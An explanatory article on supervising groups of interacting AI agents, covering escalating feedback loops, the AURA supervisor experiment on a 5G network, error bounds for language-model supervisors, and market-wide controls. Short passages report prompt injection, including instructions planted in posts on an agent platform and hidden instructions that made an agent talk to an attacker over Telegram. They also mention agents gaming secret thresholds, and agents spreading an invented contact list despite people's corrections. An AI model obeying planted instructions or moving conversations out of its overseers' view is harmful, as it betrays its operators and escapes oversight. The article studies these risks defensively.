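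Random timing may also not address the main reason language-model agents act alike. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly decide whether to request a limited resource, and suggests that they produce spikes in demand because they see the same patterns in a short history. If the resource was free in the last two rounds, for example, many of them conclude that it will be free again. Even agents with different "personalities" seem to settle on similar rules of thumb, so giving them different instructions might not produce the diversity that Hogg and Huberman's programs had.

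The paper compares the agents with a simple rule that makes the decision itself random. If 100 agents share a resource with room for 60, each requests it with 60 percent probability. On average the requests match the capacity, but they exceed it in almost half of all rounds. At 50 percent, they would exceed it in only about 2 percent of rounds, but on average 10 places would stay empty. A supervisor could apply such a rule without changing the agents, by letting only a random selection of their requests through in each round.

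## What happened when a supervisor was tested on two opposing agents?

A supervisor can check how each request would change the shared system and refuse those that break a rule, instead of letting requests through at random. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) tested such a supervisor, called AURA, on two agents with opposed goals. The agents follow fixed rules and use no language model, but the experiment includes a shared resource and delayed information, and it was run both with and without the supervisor.

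The agents control a mobile network built to the Open RAN standards, which let an operator run control programs from different vendors on the same base station. AURA's agents are *rApps*, the slower kind of control program. According to *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026), each rApp control loop takes more than a second, while loops in the faster *xApps* take between 10 milliseconds and a second.

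The base station has 51 *resource blocks*, small portions of radio spectrum that it reassigns every time slot. It serves two *slices*, or classes of traffic. The latency slice carries traffic that must arrive quickly, and the throughput slice carries traffic that needs a high data rate. Each slice has a quota, the most blocks its users can receive per slot. If the quotas add up to more than a set cap, the base station scales both down. At the start, the quotas are 22 and 18 blocks and the cap is 48.

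Every five seconds, each agent can take a step of 2 blocks:

- The *latency agent* raises the latency slice's quota if its delay exceeds 18 milliseconds, and the throughput slice's quota if its data rate falls below 8 megabits per second (Mbps). If both targets are met comfortably, it moves the quotas back towards normal.
- The *energy agent* lowers the cap if the slices use less than 72 percent of it, and raises the cap if they use more than 92 percent.

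Neither agent knows that the other exists.

### Why opposite responses escalate

If the energy agent lowers the cap, the latency slice has less capacity and its delay rises, so the latency agent claims a larger quota. If part of that quota stays unused, the energy agent treats it as waste and lowers the cap again. The loop has positive feedback because each agent responds in the opposite direction to the change it detects, and the two reversals cancel out, so one cut leads to another.

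Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe this with two functions. $B_{\rm sl}(C)$ is the smallest latency quota that meets the delay target under a cap of $C$, and $B_{\rm en}(q_1)$ is the largest cap that keeps enough of the blocks in use when the latency quota is $q_1$. Both functions fall as their input rises, and the loop gain near the balance point is

$$g = |B'_{\rm sl} \cdot B'_{\rm en}|.$$

If the latency agent claimed 1.5 more blocks for each block cut from the cap, and the energy agent cut 0.8 blocks for each extra block claimed, the gain would be 1.2.

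Their first proposition is that if $g$ is above 1 and the agents act on delayed readings, the system enters a limit cycle whose size is at least

$$\delta \left\lceil \frac{\tau}{T} \right\rceil,$$

where $\delta$ is the step size, $\tau$ the loop delay, $T$ the time between an agent's actions, and the brackets mean rounding up. With steps of 2 blocks, a delay of about 7 seconds and an action every 5 seconds, the minimum is 4 blocks.

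The proof sketch starts from the delay. An agent takes a second step before it can see the effect of its first, so it overshoots by at least 4 blocks. With a gain above 1, each pass through the loop enlarges the overshoot, and the system can't stay near its balance point. The limits on the quota and the cap keep the swings from growing forever. Since the agents also move in fixed steps, the system has a finite number of states and must eventually repeat itself.

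The last step of this argument has a gap, because a system that stays in one state also repeats itself. Positive feedback may push the quota to its highest value and the cap to its lowest, where both may stay. Bichler and colleagues' agent and pricing program stopped at the price ceiling in this way. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang leave the complete proof to a longer version of the paper.

### The admission rules

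AURA sits between the agents and the base station. An agent submits a *proposal* that declares which quantity it wants to change and by how much. AURA admits the proposal only if it passes three checks:

1. **Feasibility.** After the change, the quotas must add up to no more than the cap, the cap must not exceed 51 blocks, and the latency slice's quota must stay above a fixed floor.
2. **Dwell time.** Nobody may have changed the same quantity in the last 8 seconds.
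3. **Deadband.** The change must be at least 1 block.

If proposals conflict, AURA gives priority to restoring latency, then to throughput, then to saving energy. When it refuses a proposal, it tells the agent which rule the proposal broke, and the agent may try again after taking a new reading.

The dwell time has to be longer than the loop delay, so that an agent sees the effect of one change before it makes another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put the delay at about 7 seconds, most of which comes from the agents' five-second interval. Delivering a change to the base station took a median of 0.26 seconds over 750 measurements, and collecting readings added an estimated one second or so.

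Control engineers have long used dwell times in systems that switch between several controllers. Switching too quickly can destabilise a system even if it would be stable under each controller alone. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, prove that a linear system stays stable if the number of switches in any period of length $t$ is at most

$$N_0 + \frac{t}{\tau_D}$$

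and the average dwell time $\tau_D$ is long enough. This has the same form as the token bucket's limit, so it permits an occasional burst of switches. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, extend the approach to delayed systems, with a condition that combines a maximum delay with a minimum average dwell time.

A dwell time also keeps a bad setting in place. Hespanha and Morse warn that in a nonlinear system, the state can grow without bound while the supervisor waits to switch. One remedy is to delay only changes in the risky direction. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes such a rule for a system that adds and removes copies of a program as demand changes. By default, the system ignores deviations of up to 10 percent from its target (a deadband). Before removing copies, it looks back over five minutes and uses the highest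 number of copies recommended in that time, but it can add copies without this wait.

### What the convergence proof covers

The second proposition is that AURA brings the system to rest. If the dwell time exceeds the loop delay and the deadband is no larger than one step, AURA admits only a finite number of changes, and the system then stops within one deadband of a state that satisfies the feasibility rules. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang don't claim that this state is good for either agent.

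They argue that with up-to-date readings, every admitted change improves the most important unmet goal without harming a more important one that is already met. Because there are finitely many states, the improvements must eventually stop. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) gives the general result behind this argument. Some games have a *potential function*, a single number that rises whenever any player improves its own outcome. If such a game is finite, players who keep making these improvements one at a time must eventually reach a state where none of them can gain by changing alone.

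The sketch doesn't establish that AURA's agents are in such a game. It assumes that a proposal harmful to a more important goal would break a feasibility rule, but those rules only concern the number of blocks. With quotas totalling 40, the energy agent could lower the cap from 48 to 46 and satisfy every rule, even if the latency slice then missed its target.

The dwell time also applies to each quantity separately. The latency agent can raise its quota one second after the energy agent lowers the cap, using a reading taken before the cut. A supervisor could prevent this by using one timer for all quantities that affect each other.

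Even perfectly current readings would remove only the overshoot caused by delay. The two warehouse bidders saw each other's latest bids and still escalated, because their gain was above 1. If the gain between AURA's agents is also above 1, waiting only slows them down. The feasibility rules can stop them because they set a hard limit.

### The four test conditions

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran real 5G software on a single server, with simulated radio and one device in each slice. They did five 360-second runs in each of four conditions. Both devices received 15 Mbps for the first minute. Then the load on the latency slice twice rose to 22 Mbps for 90 seconds and fell back for 60 seconds. In the table, movement is the difference between the highest and lowest value after the first 40 seconds. A violation is a measurement window in which a slice missed its target.

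| Condition | Movement of latency quota, in blocks | Movement of cap, in blocks | Latency violations | Throughput violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allocations, no agents | 0 | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Latency agent only | 19.0 | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents, no supervisor | 10.4 | 8.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with AURA | 1.4 | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

AURA almost eliminated cap movement and throughput violations. But fixed allocations did about as well on both measures, and a supervisor that refused every proposal would have produced the same result as fixed allocations. AURA's visible advantage over them was that its cap settled at about 44 blocks instead of 48. The cap was only a proxy for energy use, so it is unknown whether the lower cap saved any energy.

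The interaction between the agents doesn't explain the throughput violations either, because they were most frequent when the latency agent ran alone.

The quotas don't fully explain them either. When the latency agent ran alone, the latency quota moved by 26 blocks over the full run, which would take it from 22 to 48. If the throughput quota stayed at 18, scaling would still leave the throughput slice about 13 blocks. In a calibration test with one device, 13 blocks carried 17 Mbps, about twice the 8 Mbps target.

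The simulator may have caused part of the problem. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang found earlier that when the server had to simulate two devices at once, one could lose its throughput, and that some uneven quotas could trigger this even at lower loads. Certain program threads were 64 to 71 percent busy at the time. They rule out this cause in the main experiment because the base station's processor cores were only about 10 percent busy. But that figure appears to be an average over eight cores, and one thread that kept a core 70 percent busy would raise the average by less than 9 percentage points.

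### Did the agents destabilise each other?

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that the cap does not change when either agent runs alone, but they report no run with only the energy agent. The latency agent has no rule for changing the cap, so it could not have changed it.

The calibration figures allow a rough estimate of what the energy agent would have done alone. At 17 Mbps for 13 blocks, the initial load would use about 23 blocks, or 48 percent of the cap. The agent would lower the cap by about 18 blocks, to about 30. With both agents active, the cap moved 18.8 blocks over the full run. The energy agent would also raise the cap by 2 blocks when the load rose and lower it again when the load fell. The estimate doesn't account for all of the 8.4 blocks of movement after the first 40 seconds, so the agents may have affected each other. A run with the energy agent alone would show how much.

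The evidence for a limit cycle is weaker still. During the second rise and fall in load, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs. The formula predicts at least 4, which only one run reached. A movement of 2 blocks is a single step, which need not be part of an oscillation. A limit cycle would also have kept its size, but the average movement in the second cycle was 2.0 blocks, much less than over the whole period after the first 40 seconds.

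In the supposed loop, the energy agent may have had little effect on the latency agent's requests. The latency slice missed its target in more than 80 percent of windows in every condition, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute to the simulator's uneven delays. Its initial quota of 22 blocks could probably carry about 26 Mbps, more than the heaviest load it received, so extra blocks would have made little difference to the delay. The latency agent would then have kept asking for more blocks whatever the energy agent did. So the experiment doesn't show that the loop gain was above 1.

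### What stopped the movement

AURA refused 548 proposals in its five runs. The feasibility rule caused 537 of these refusals and the dwell time caused 11. The deadband caused none, because the agents always asked for changes of 2 blocks and the deadband was 1.

Judging from the starting values, the system probably came to rest because no spare blocks were left. The quotas initially totalled 40 and the cap was 48, which left 8 spare blocks, or four steps. In a typical run, the latency quota rose to about 26 and the cap fell to about 44, at which point the quotas added up to exactly the cap. AURA then had to refuse any further increase in a quota or cut in the cap, so neither agent could get any closer to its goal.

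The agents kept making proposals even though AURA refused about 110 per run, in which two agents acting every five seconds have 144 turns. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute the refusals mainly to the energy agent's attempts to lower the cap, but their count of feasibility refusals doesn't distinguish between the agents. The system settled because a limit blocked both agents, and there is no sign that their responses to each other became weaker. The experiment provides almost no evidence about damping by dwell time or deadband.

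The rise in latency violations under AURA is probably not due to chance. The gap between AURA and fixed allocations is about three standard errors, though there were only five runs of each. When Hashemi Natanzi and Tang fixed the quotas and cap at the values where AURA had settled and ran the network without agents, violations were 87.0 percent, about 6 points lower than with AURA. They suspect that AURA's repeated updates to the base station caused the difference, but haven't confirmed it.

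They don't report how often priority decided between conflicting proposals. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested priority by itself in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*. Their experiment used a real radio link, three phones and two programs that set the same quotas every ten seconds. One program favoured a priority slice and the other divided the blocks equally. Without a supervisor, each kept overwriting the other's setting. When a supervisor always rejected the second program's conflicting settings, the standard deviation of throughput fell from 2.96 to 0.65 Mbps, with ten runs in each condition.

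Priority worked there, but only by ignoring one program whenever the two disagreed. The first program calculated its settings from the share of phones in the priority slice, and the second from the number of slices. Neither responded to the effects of the other's changes, so there was no feedback loop to damp. In *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024) point out that simple priority may not give the best result, and look for a setting that satisfies both programs as far as possible.

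AURA fills a narrower gap than Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest. They say existing methods assume that the operator knows the programs in advance, but *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) describes several methods that detect or resolve conflicts while the programs are running.

### Composite proposals and a better test

With the quotas at 26 and 18 and the cap at 44, the latency agent can't get 2 more blocks unless the cap rises too. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest *composite proposals*, which change several quantities at once. The agent could ask to raise its quota to 28 and the cap to 46, and AURA would admit both changes or neither. The proposal would be feasible because the quotas would total 46, equal to the new cap.

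This would free the latency agent but leave the energy agent stuck, since the quotas would still add up to the cap. If the delay stayed above its target, the latency agent could repeat the request until the cap reached 50 blocks, when one more step would exceed the 51 available. A supervisor that allows composite proposals therefore needs a rule for giving blocks back, or a check that the last increase reduced the delay.

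To find out which rule does what, an experimenter would have to perform an *ablation*, which means switching off or varying one part of the system at a time. The most useful comparisons would be these:

| Change to the experiment | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Run the energy agent alone | Does the cap move without the latency agent? |
| Keep the dwell time but switch off the feasibility rule | Does waiting alone stop the movement? |
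| Use only the feasibility rule | Do the other rules add anything? |
| Vary the agents' steps from 1 to 4 blocks, with a deadband of 2 | Does ignoring small changes help? |
| Lengthen the loop delay to 12 seconds | Does the minimum swing grow from 4 to 6 blocks, as the formula predicts? |
| Keep the load constant for an hour | Does an oscillation continue without new disturbances? |

Agents that act every five seconds must wait ten seconds between changes whether the dwell time is 6 or 8 seconds, although only 8 exceeds the loop delay. To test whether the dwell time must exceed the loop delay, the agents would have to act more often, say once a second. Each comparison should also record how quickly the system responds to a real rise in demand, because otherwise a supervisor that refuses everything will look best.

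Language-model agents would need a separate test. AURA's agents exchanged no messages, made no offers and always repeated the same steps, so the results don't show how negotiating agents would respond to a refusal. A test with two agents also can't show whether the rules would work for twenty. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang plan to try a learned controller or a language model next, on a network with real radio. In *Agoran*, language-model agents negotiate over 5G resources through a mediator, but they agree in a single round, so they have little chance to escalate. A test of damping would have to let the agents respond to each other over many rounds.

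## What limits a supervisor's reliability and reach?

AURA applied fixed rules, so anyone who read them could predict which proposals it would refuse. A language model in its place might notice problems that no rule covers, but it could also make mistakes nobody predicted. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey systems in which a language model sets goals and limits for faster controllers, and ask when the model's mistakes do only limited harm.

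### How much error a stable group can absorb

Their answer is that the group stays within a limited range if two conditions hold. First, the group must be *input-to-state stable*, which means that a bounded disturbance pushes it only a bounded distance from normal, and that it settles again once the disturbance stops. Second, the model's error, which is the gap between the limit it sets and the ideal one, must be bounded. The range widens with this error and with the time between the model's decisions.

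Suppose a language model limits agents' calls to a shared service, and the ideal limit drifts by up to $r$ calls a minute. The model sets a new limit every $T$ minutes, using readings that are $\tau$ minutes old, and misjudges the ideal by at most $\varepsilon$. Just before its next decision, the limit can be wrong by $\varepsilon + r(T+\tau)$. If an error of this size adds the same number of calls to the excess every minute, and a fraction $a$ of the excess carries over to the next minute, the excess eventually stays within

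$$\frac{\varepsilon + r(T+\tau)}{1-a}.$$

The table gives this range for $\varepsilon = 15$, $r = 2$ and $\tau = 1$.

| Time between decisions | Half the excess carries over | 90 percent carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 74 calls | 370 calls |
| 30 minutes | 154 calls | 770 calls |

Deciding more often helps only up to a point. A model that set a new limit every minute would still allow 38 excess calls in the first column, mostly because of its own misjudgement.

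Du and Chan call their result a design template, not a theorem, because each system's designer still has to show that both conditions hold. The first condition fails in the cases where a supervisor matters most. The formula gives no limit once $a$ reaches 1, and each round of the warehouse auction multiplies a change by 1.21. The template therefore applies to a supervisor that fine-tunes a group that already settles. If the group is running away, its stability depends on the supervisor's own decisions, and the template doesn't specify how good those decisions have to be. A price ceiling or another fixed limit has to contain the group first.

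### Can anyone check the error bound?

Du and Chan's second condition allows errors of any size, as long as they are rare. But a supervisor makes many decisions. If it decides every ten minutes and 1 percent of its decisions are badly wrong, it has a 76 percent chance of making at least one bad decision a day.

Testing can't easily show that large errors are rare enough. After 1,000 test decisions without a large error, the true rate could still plausibly be 0.3 percent, or about three large errors a week. Ruling out more than one a year would take about 158,000 test decisions without a large error. Even then, the results would apply only to situations like those tested, and negotiating agents can change their behaviour in response to the supervisor.

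A language model's own confidence is a poor guide because, as Du and Chan point out, the model can remain confident when it is wrong. One remedy they discuss, *conformal prediction*, uses past cases with known answers to work out how many candidate answers the model must keep so that the right one is among them, say, 95 percent of the time. If several candidates remain, the model can ask a person. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones, and it does not limit the harm done in the other 5 percent. Du and Chan conclude that no current method provides the error bound in general, and they consider this the field's most important open theoretical problem.

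A designer can avoid the problem by enforcing a bound on the model's error instead of measuring one. Suppose a short program rejects any limit the model proposes below 80 or above 120 calls. As long as the ideal limit lies in that range, the error can't exceed 40. Engineers then need to know only how much the service can handle, which is much easier to check than a language model. But if the ideal limit rises to 150, the program will still cap the agents at 120 until someone changes it.

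### Fixed rules or a language model?

No study seems to have put both kinds of supervisor in charge of the same negotiating agents, which a fair comparison would require. The nearest evidence comes from physical systems. In one experiment that Du and Chan describe, researchers let versions of GPT-4o control the climate of a greenhouse with live plants. Du and Chan conclude that the models' competence at this kind of direct control is real but uneven and comes with no guarantees.

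Du and Chan are more positive about drone swarms in which a language model only proposes movements. In SwarmGPT, a model suggests points for the drones to fly through, and an optimisation program corrects those points before the drones move. Du and Chan consider this the only approach to coordinating many agents that offers a real safety guarantee today. But the guarantee is about avoiding collisions, where the program can calculate the distance between two drones exactly. To prevent escalation, it would need a similarly clear measure, such as how far the price has risen since bidding began.

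The program also needs a default for when it has to keep rejecting the model's proposals. Du and Chan report that systems that send a plan back for correction often run out of time before the model produces a valid one.

A language-model supervisor is also vulnerable because it reads text that its subordinates may have written. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts. An agent could plant instructions for its supervisor in the same way. A fixed-rule supervisor that reads only prices and times can't follow such instructions, though an agent may still learn to stay just under its thresholds.

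Given these weaknesses, it may be better to have fixed rules enforce the hard limits and to use the model for questions the rules can't settle, such as whether a jump in orders has an ordinary cause.

### Blind spots that supervisors share with their agents

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a supervisor built on the same kind of model as its agents can inherit their biases and become part of the same feedback loops. Adding more supervisors may not help, because they can also come to agree with each other.

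Their argument is conceptual, but it has some evidence behind it. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of over 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Each question had four options, so random mistakes would have matched only a third of the time. Suppose a supervisor makes its own demand forecast and raises an alarm if an agent's forecast differs. At that rate of agreement, it would miss about 60 percent of the cases in which both are wrong.

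Using different models does not always prevent shared errors. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, then created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The agents used different models, but they all relied on the same false evidence.

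Bisconti and colleagues therefore recommend diverse signals, redundant ways of observing the agents, and separate authority for different supervisors. In the warehouse auction, a language model could read the agents' messages while a simple program tracked the bids in the platform's own records. A false claim in a message would then mislead only the language model.

If two supervisors share authority over the agents, designers must decide whether either can pause them alone. Suppose each supervisor misses 10 percent of runaway loops and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of ordinary days, and their errors are independent. If either can pause the agents, together they miss only 1 percent of loops but cause a needless pause on almost 10 percent of ordinary days. If both must agree, needless pauses almost disappear, but they miss 19 percent of loops. If a runaway loop would do much more harm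 than a needless pause, either supervisor should be able to stop the agents, and restarting them should require both.

### When the supervisor adds to the oscillation

A supervisor that responds to the aggregate state creates a second feedback loop around the group. Its readings are out of date by the time its decision takes effect, and Du and Chan count a language model's thinking time as part of this delay.

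Suppose agents share a queue of work and remove 30 percent of the excess every minute, using current readings. The supervisor orders them to also remove a share of what the excess was three minutes earlier. A disturbance holds the excess at 10 for several minutes, then ends. The table shows what happens next.

| Minute | No supervisor | Supervisor removes 20 percent | Supervisor removes 80 percent |
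|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.4 | −2.7 | −17.9 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 24.5 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −35.2 |

The agents would have settled without help. The stronger supervisor makes them swing further and further because it acts on old readings. With current readings, the same 80 percent correction would have removed almost the whole excess within a minute. With a three-minute delay, the supervisor can safely remove up to about 58 percent. The small-gain condition shows that below 30 percent, the queue settles however old the readings are. That lower limit is safer for a language model, because its response time can vary a good deal.

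An operator can check whether the supervisor is causing an oscillation by freezing its settings for a while, with the hard limits still in place, and seeing whether the swings shrink.

A supervisor can also fail by not responding. Du and Chan treat a failed call to the model like a lost network packet, so the last setting remains in force. That may be reasonable for an ordinary call limit, but it is dangerous if the supervisor had just let an agent exceed a price ceiling. Such permissions should expire unless the supervisor renews them.

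### Who can see the group, and who can stop it?

Even a reliable supervisor can act only on what it can observe and control. Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents by how much governance the agents share.

| Setting | Who sees the aggregate state | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation, if it combines its agents' records | That organisation |
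| Several organisations accept shared rules | The platform, for activity it hosts or that members report | Each organisation for its own agents, and the platform for what passes through it |
| Open environment | Nobody | Each organisation, for its own agents only |

An organisation that runs every agent has the most power over them, but its staff may not keep up with the reviewing. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for human reviewers and slowing or pausing less important agents when the work exceeds it. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. A stop order has to reach any helpers an agent has started, or they may keep running after the agent stops.

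Online marketplaces belong to the middle setting. Each of the two Amazon booksellers controlled only one side of the feedback loop, but Amazon hosted both prices and could have capped them.

In an open environment, a firm can still break any two-party loop that passes through its own agent. If a rival always bids 10 percent above the firm's last bid, the firm can tell its agent to stop raising its own bid. That ends the bidding, though the firm may lose the auction. The firm can't stop a loop between two other bidders, even if that loop raises the price the firm pays. Reid and colleagues advise firms either to restrict what their agents can do or to join voluntary schemes for identifying trustworthy partners, but say most of the infrastructure for such schemes is immature.

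A group of agents can also move beyond its supervisor's reach without anyone deciding that it should. A firm may think it governs a whole customer-service system until customers start sending their own agents. An agent can also follow a link to an outside channel. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which hidden instructions caused an agent to open a new chat connection and respond to an attacker over Telegram. A supervisor watching only the original channel would have missed that conversation.

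### Monitoring, delays and breakers for a whole market

For markets with shared rules, Reid and colleagues propose that the platform monitor the whole population of agents. It could measure how many customers' agents switch sellers at once, or how closely sellers' price changes match. Since no member sees enough alone, the membership agreement would require firms to share data. In 2025, the payments network Swift ran a trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The trial suggests that competitors will pool some information, but it didn't test whether pooled data can reveal a runaway loop.

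Reid and colleagues also propose a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, which they expect to damp feedback and give people time to respond. That is plausible when bidders escalate, because the price would climb more slowly, but the delay can do harm when agents crowd onto the same option.

Reid and colleagues give the example of a market in which many customers' agents rush to the cheapest seller, which then raises its price, so they rush to the next. Suppose 1,000 agents an hour decide to switch to one seller, which raises its price once 500 have arrived. If switches take effect immediately, the seller gains 500 customers before raising its price. If they take effect two hours later, 2,500 agents have already decided to switch by the time the 500th arrives, making the rush five times as large. To prevent this, the platform could make each agent check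 the price again and confirm before the switch takes effect. Reid and colleagues also recommend cancellation periods, but to let people undo deals they didn't intend.

The third proposal is a staged circuit breaker. As total use of a shared resource rises, the platform first limits the rate of requests and finally pauses the whole system. Reid and colleagues would keep the thresholds secret so that agents can't game them. Secrecy should weaken the magnet effect, because an agent can't rush to act just before a threshold it doesn't know. But agents may learn roughly where the thresholds are after a few pauses, and firms will find it harder to plan around a hidden rule or to challenge it.

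The evidence for these proposals is mostly indirect. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. With neutral instructions, the agents quickly exhausted the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. This shows that the problem can occur, but it doesn't show that a staged breaker would solve it. Reid and colleagues rely on an analogy with stock exchanges to support breakers in markets, and they give a reason to expect delays to help but no measured effect.

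### What regulators could require

A platform may have little reason to slow trading that earns it fees, so governments might have to impose some of these controls. A regulator could require agents to pause, or to return to their earlier strategies, when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. It could also limit how many agents interact at once, or charge them more when the system is crowded.

Limits on updates would guard against a new model that raises a group's loop gain from 0.8 to 1.2 overnight. Suppose the gain rises in proportion to the share of agents that use the model. If 10 percent of the agents switch each day, the gain is 0.96 after four days and reaches 1 on the fifth. By the fourth day, a disturbance takes 17 rounds to halve instead of three, so a supervisor that tests the group's recovery daily has time to stop the rollout. Limiting how much a learning agent may change its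 strategy in one update would work similarly.

Financial regulators already require some controls on trading algorithms. In the European Union, trading firms must limit the price and size of their orders and the number of messages they send, and must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must also cap how often an algorithm can repeat a strategy before a staff member must re-enable it. Exchanges must be able to slow or halt trading. In the United States, brokers with direct access to a market must check orders automatically before sending them.

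These rules are a good model for AI agents because none of them requires anyone to predict how the algorithms will interact. But they do require a regulator to know which firm is responsible for each algorithm. Reid and colleagues point out that in an open environment, no central body can require agents to have identities, let alone shut them down.

### The costs of central supervision

How disruptive a delay is depends on the market. Ten seconds per offer would add about half a minute to a typical three-round negotiation between language-model agents. The same delay would be unworkable in online advertising, where auctions finish in milliseconds. If one platform imposes delays and another doesn't, agents that need to act quickly may move to the second, where the supervisor can't observe them.

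Centralising supervision also concentrates failures. Suppose 100 groups each have their own supervisor, which fails on one day in 100. On an average day, one group is unsupervised. If a single supervisor with the same failure rate covered all 100 groups, each failure would leave them all unsupervised at once. Its mistakes would also spread, because one wrong setting can misdirect many loops at once, as Du and Chan warn. Each group therefore needs rate limits that keep working when the central supervisor fails.

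Firms may be reluctant to show a supervisor their bids and orders, but the supervisor doesn't always need that much detail. To help calculate the variance ratio, which shows whether agents are moving in step, each firm could report one variance instead of every order, though the platform would need some way to detect false reports. For other checks, Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that let an agent prove, for example, that it has enough money without revealing its balance.

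The supervisor must also be careful not to show competing sellers each other's prices, since seeing a rival's prices helped the agents in Bichler and colleagues' study keep their own high. It can still use the price data to look for runaway loops.

That precaution doesn't remove the conflict between stability and competition. A limit on price cuts can stop a ruinous price war, but it also protects sellers from ordinary competition, so customers pay higher prices. A supervisor could restrict only cuts below cost, but it would then need to know each seller's costs, which sellers have good reason to keep private.
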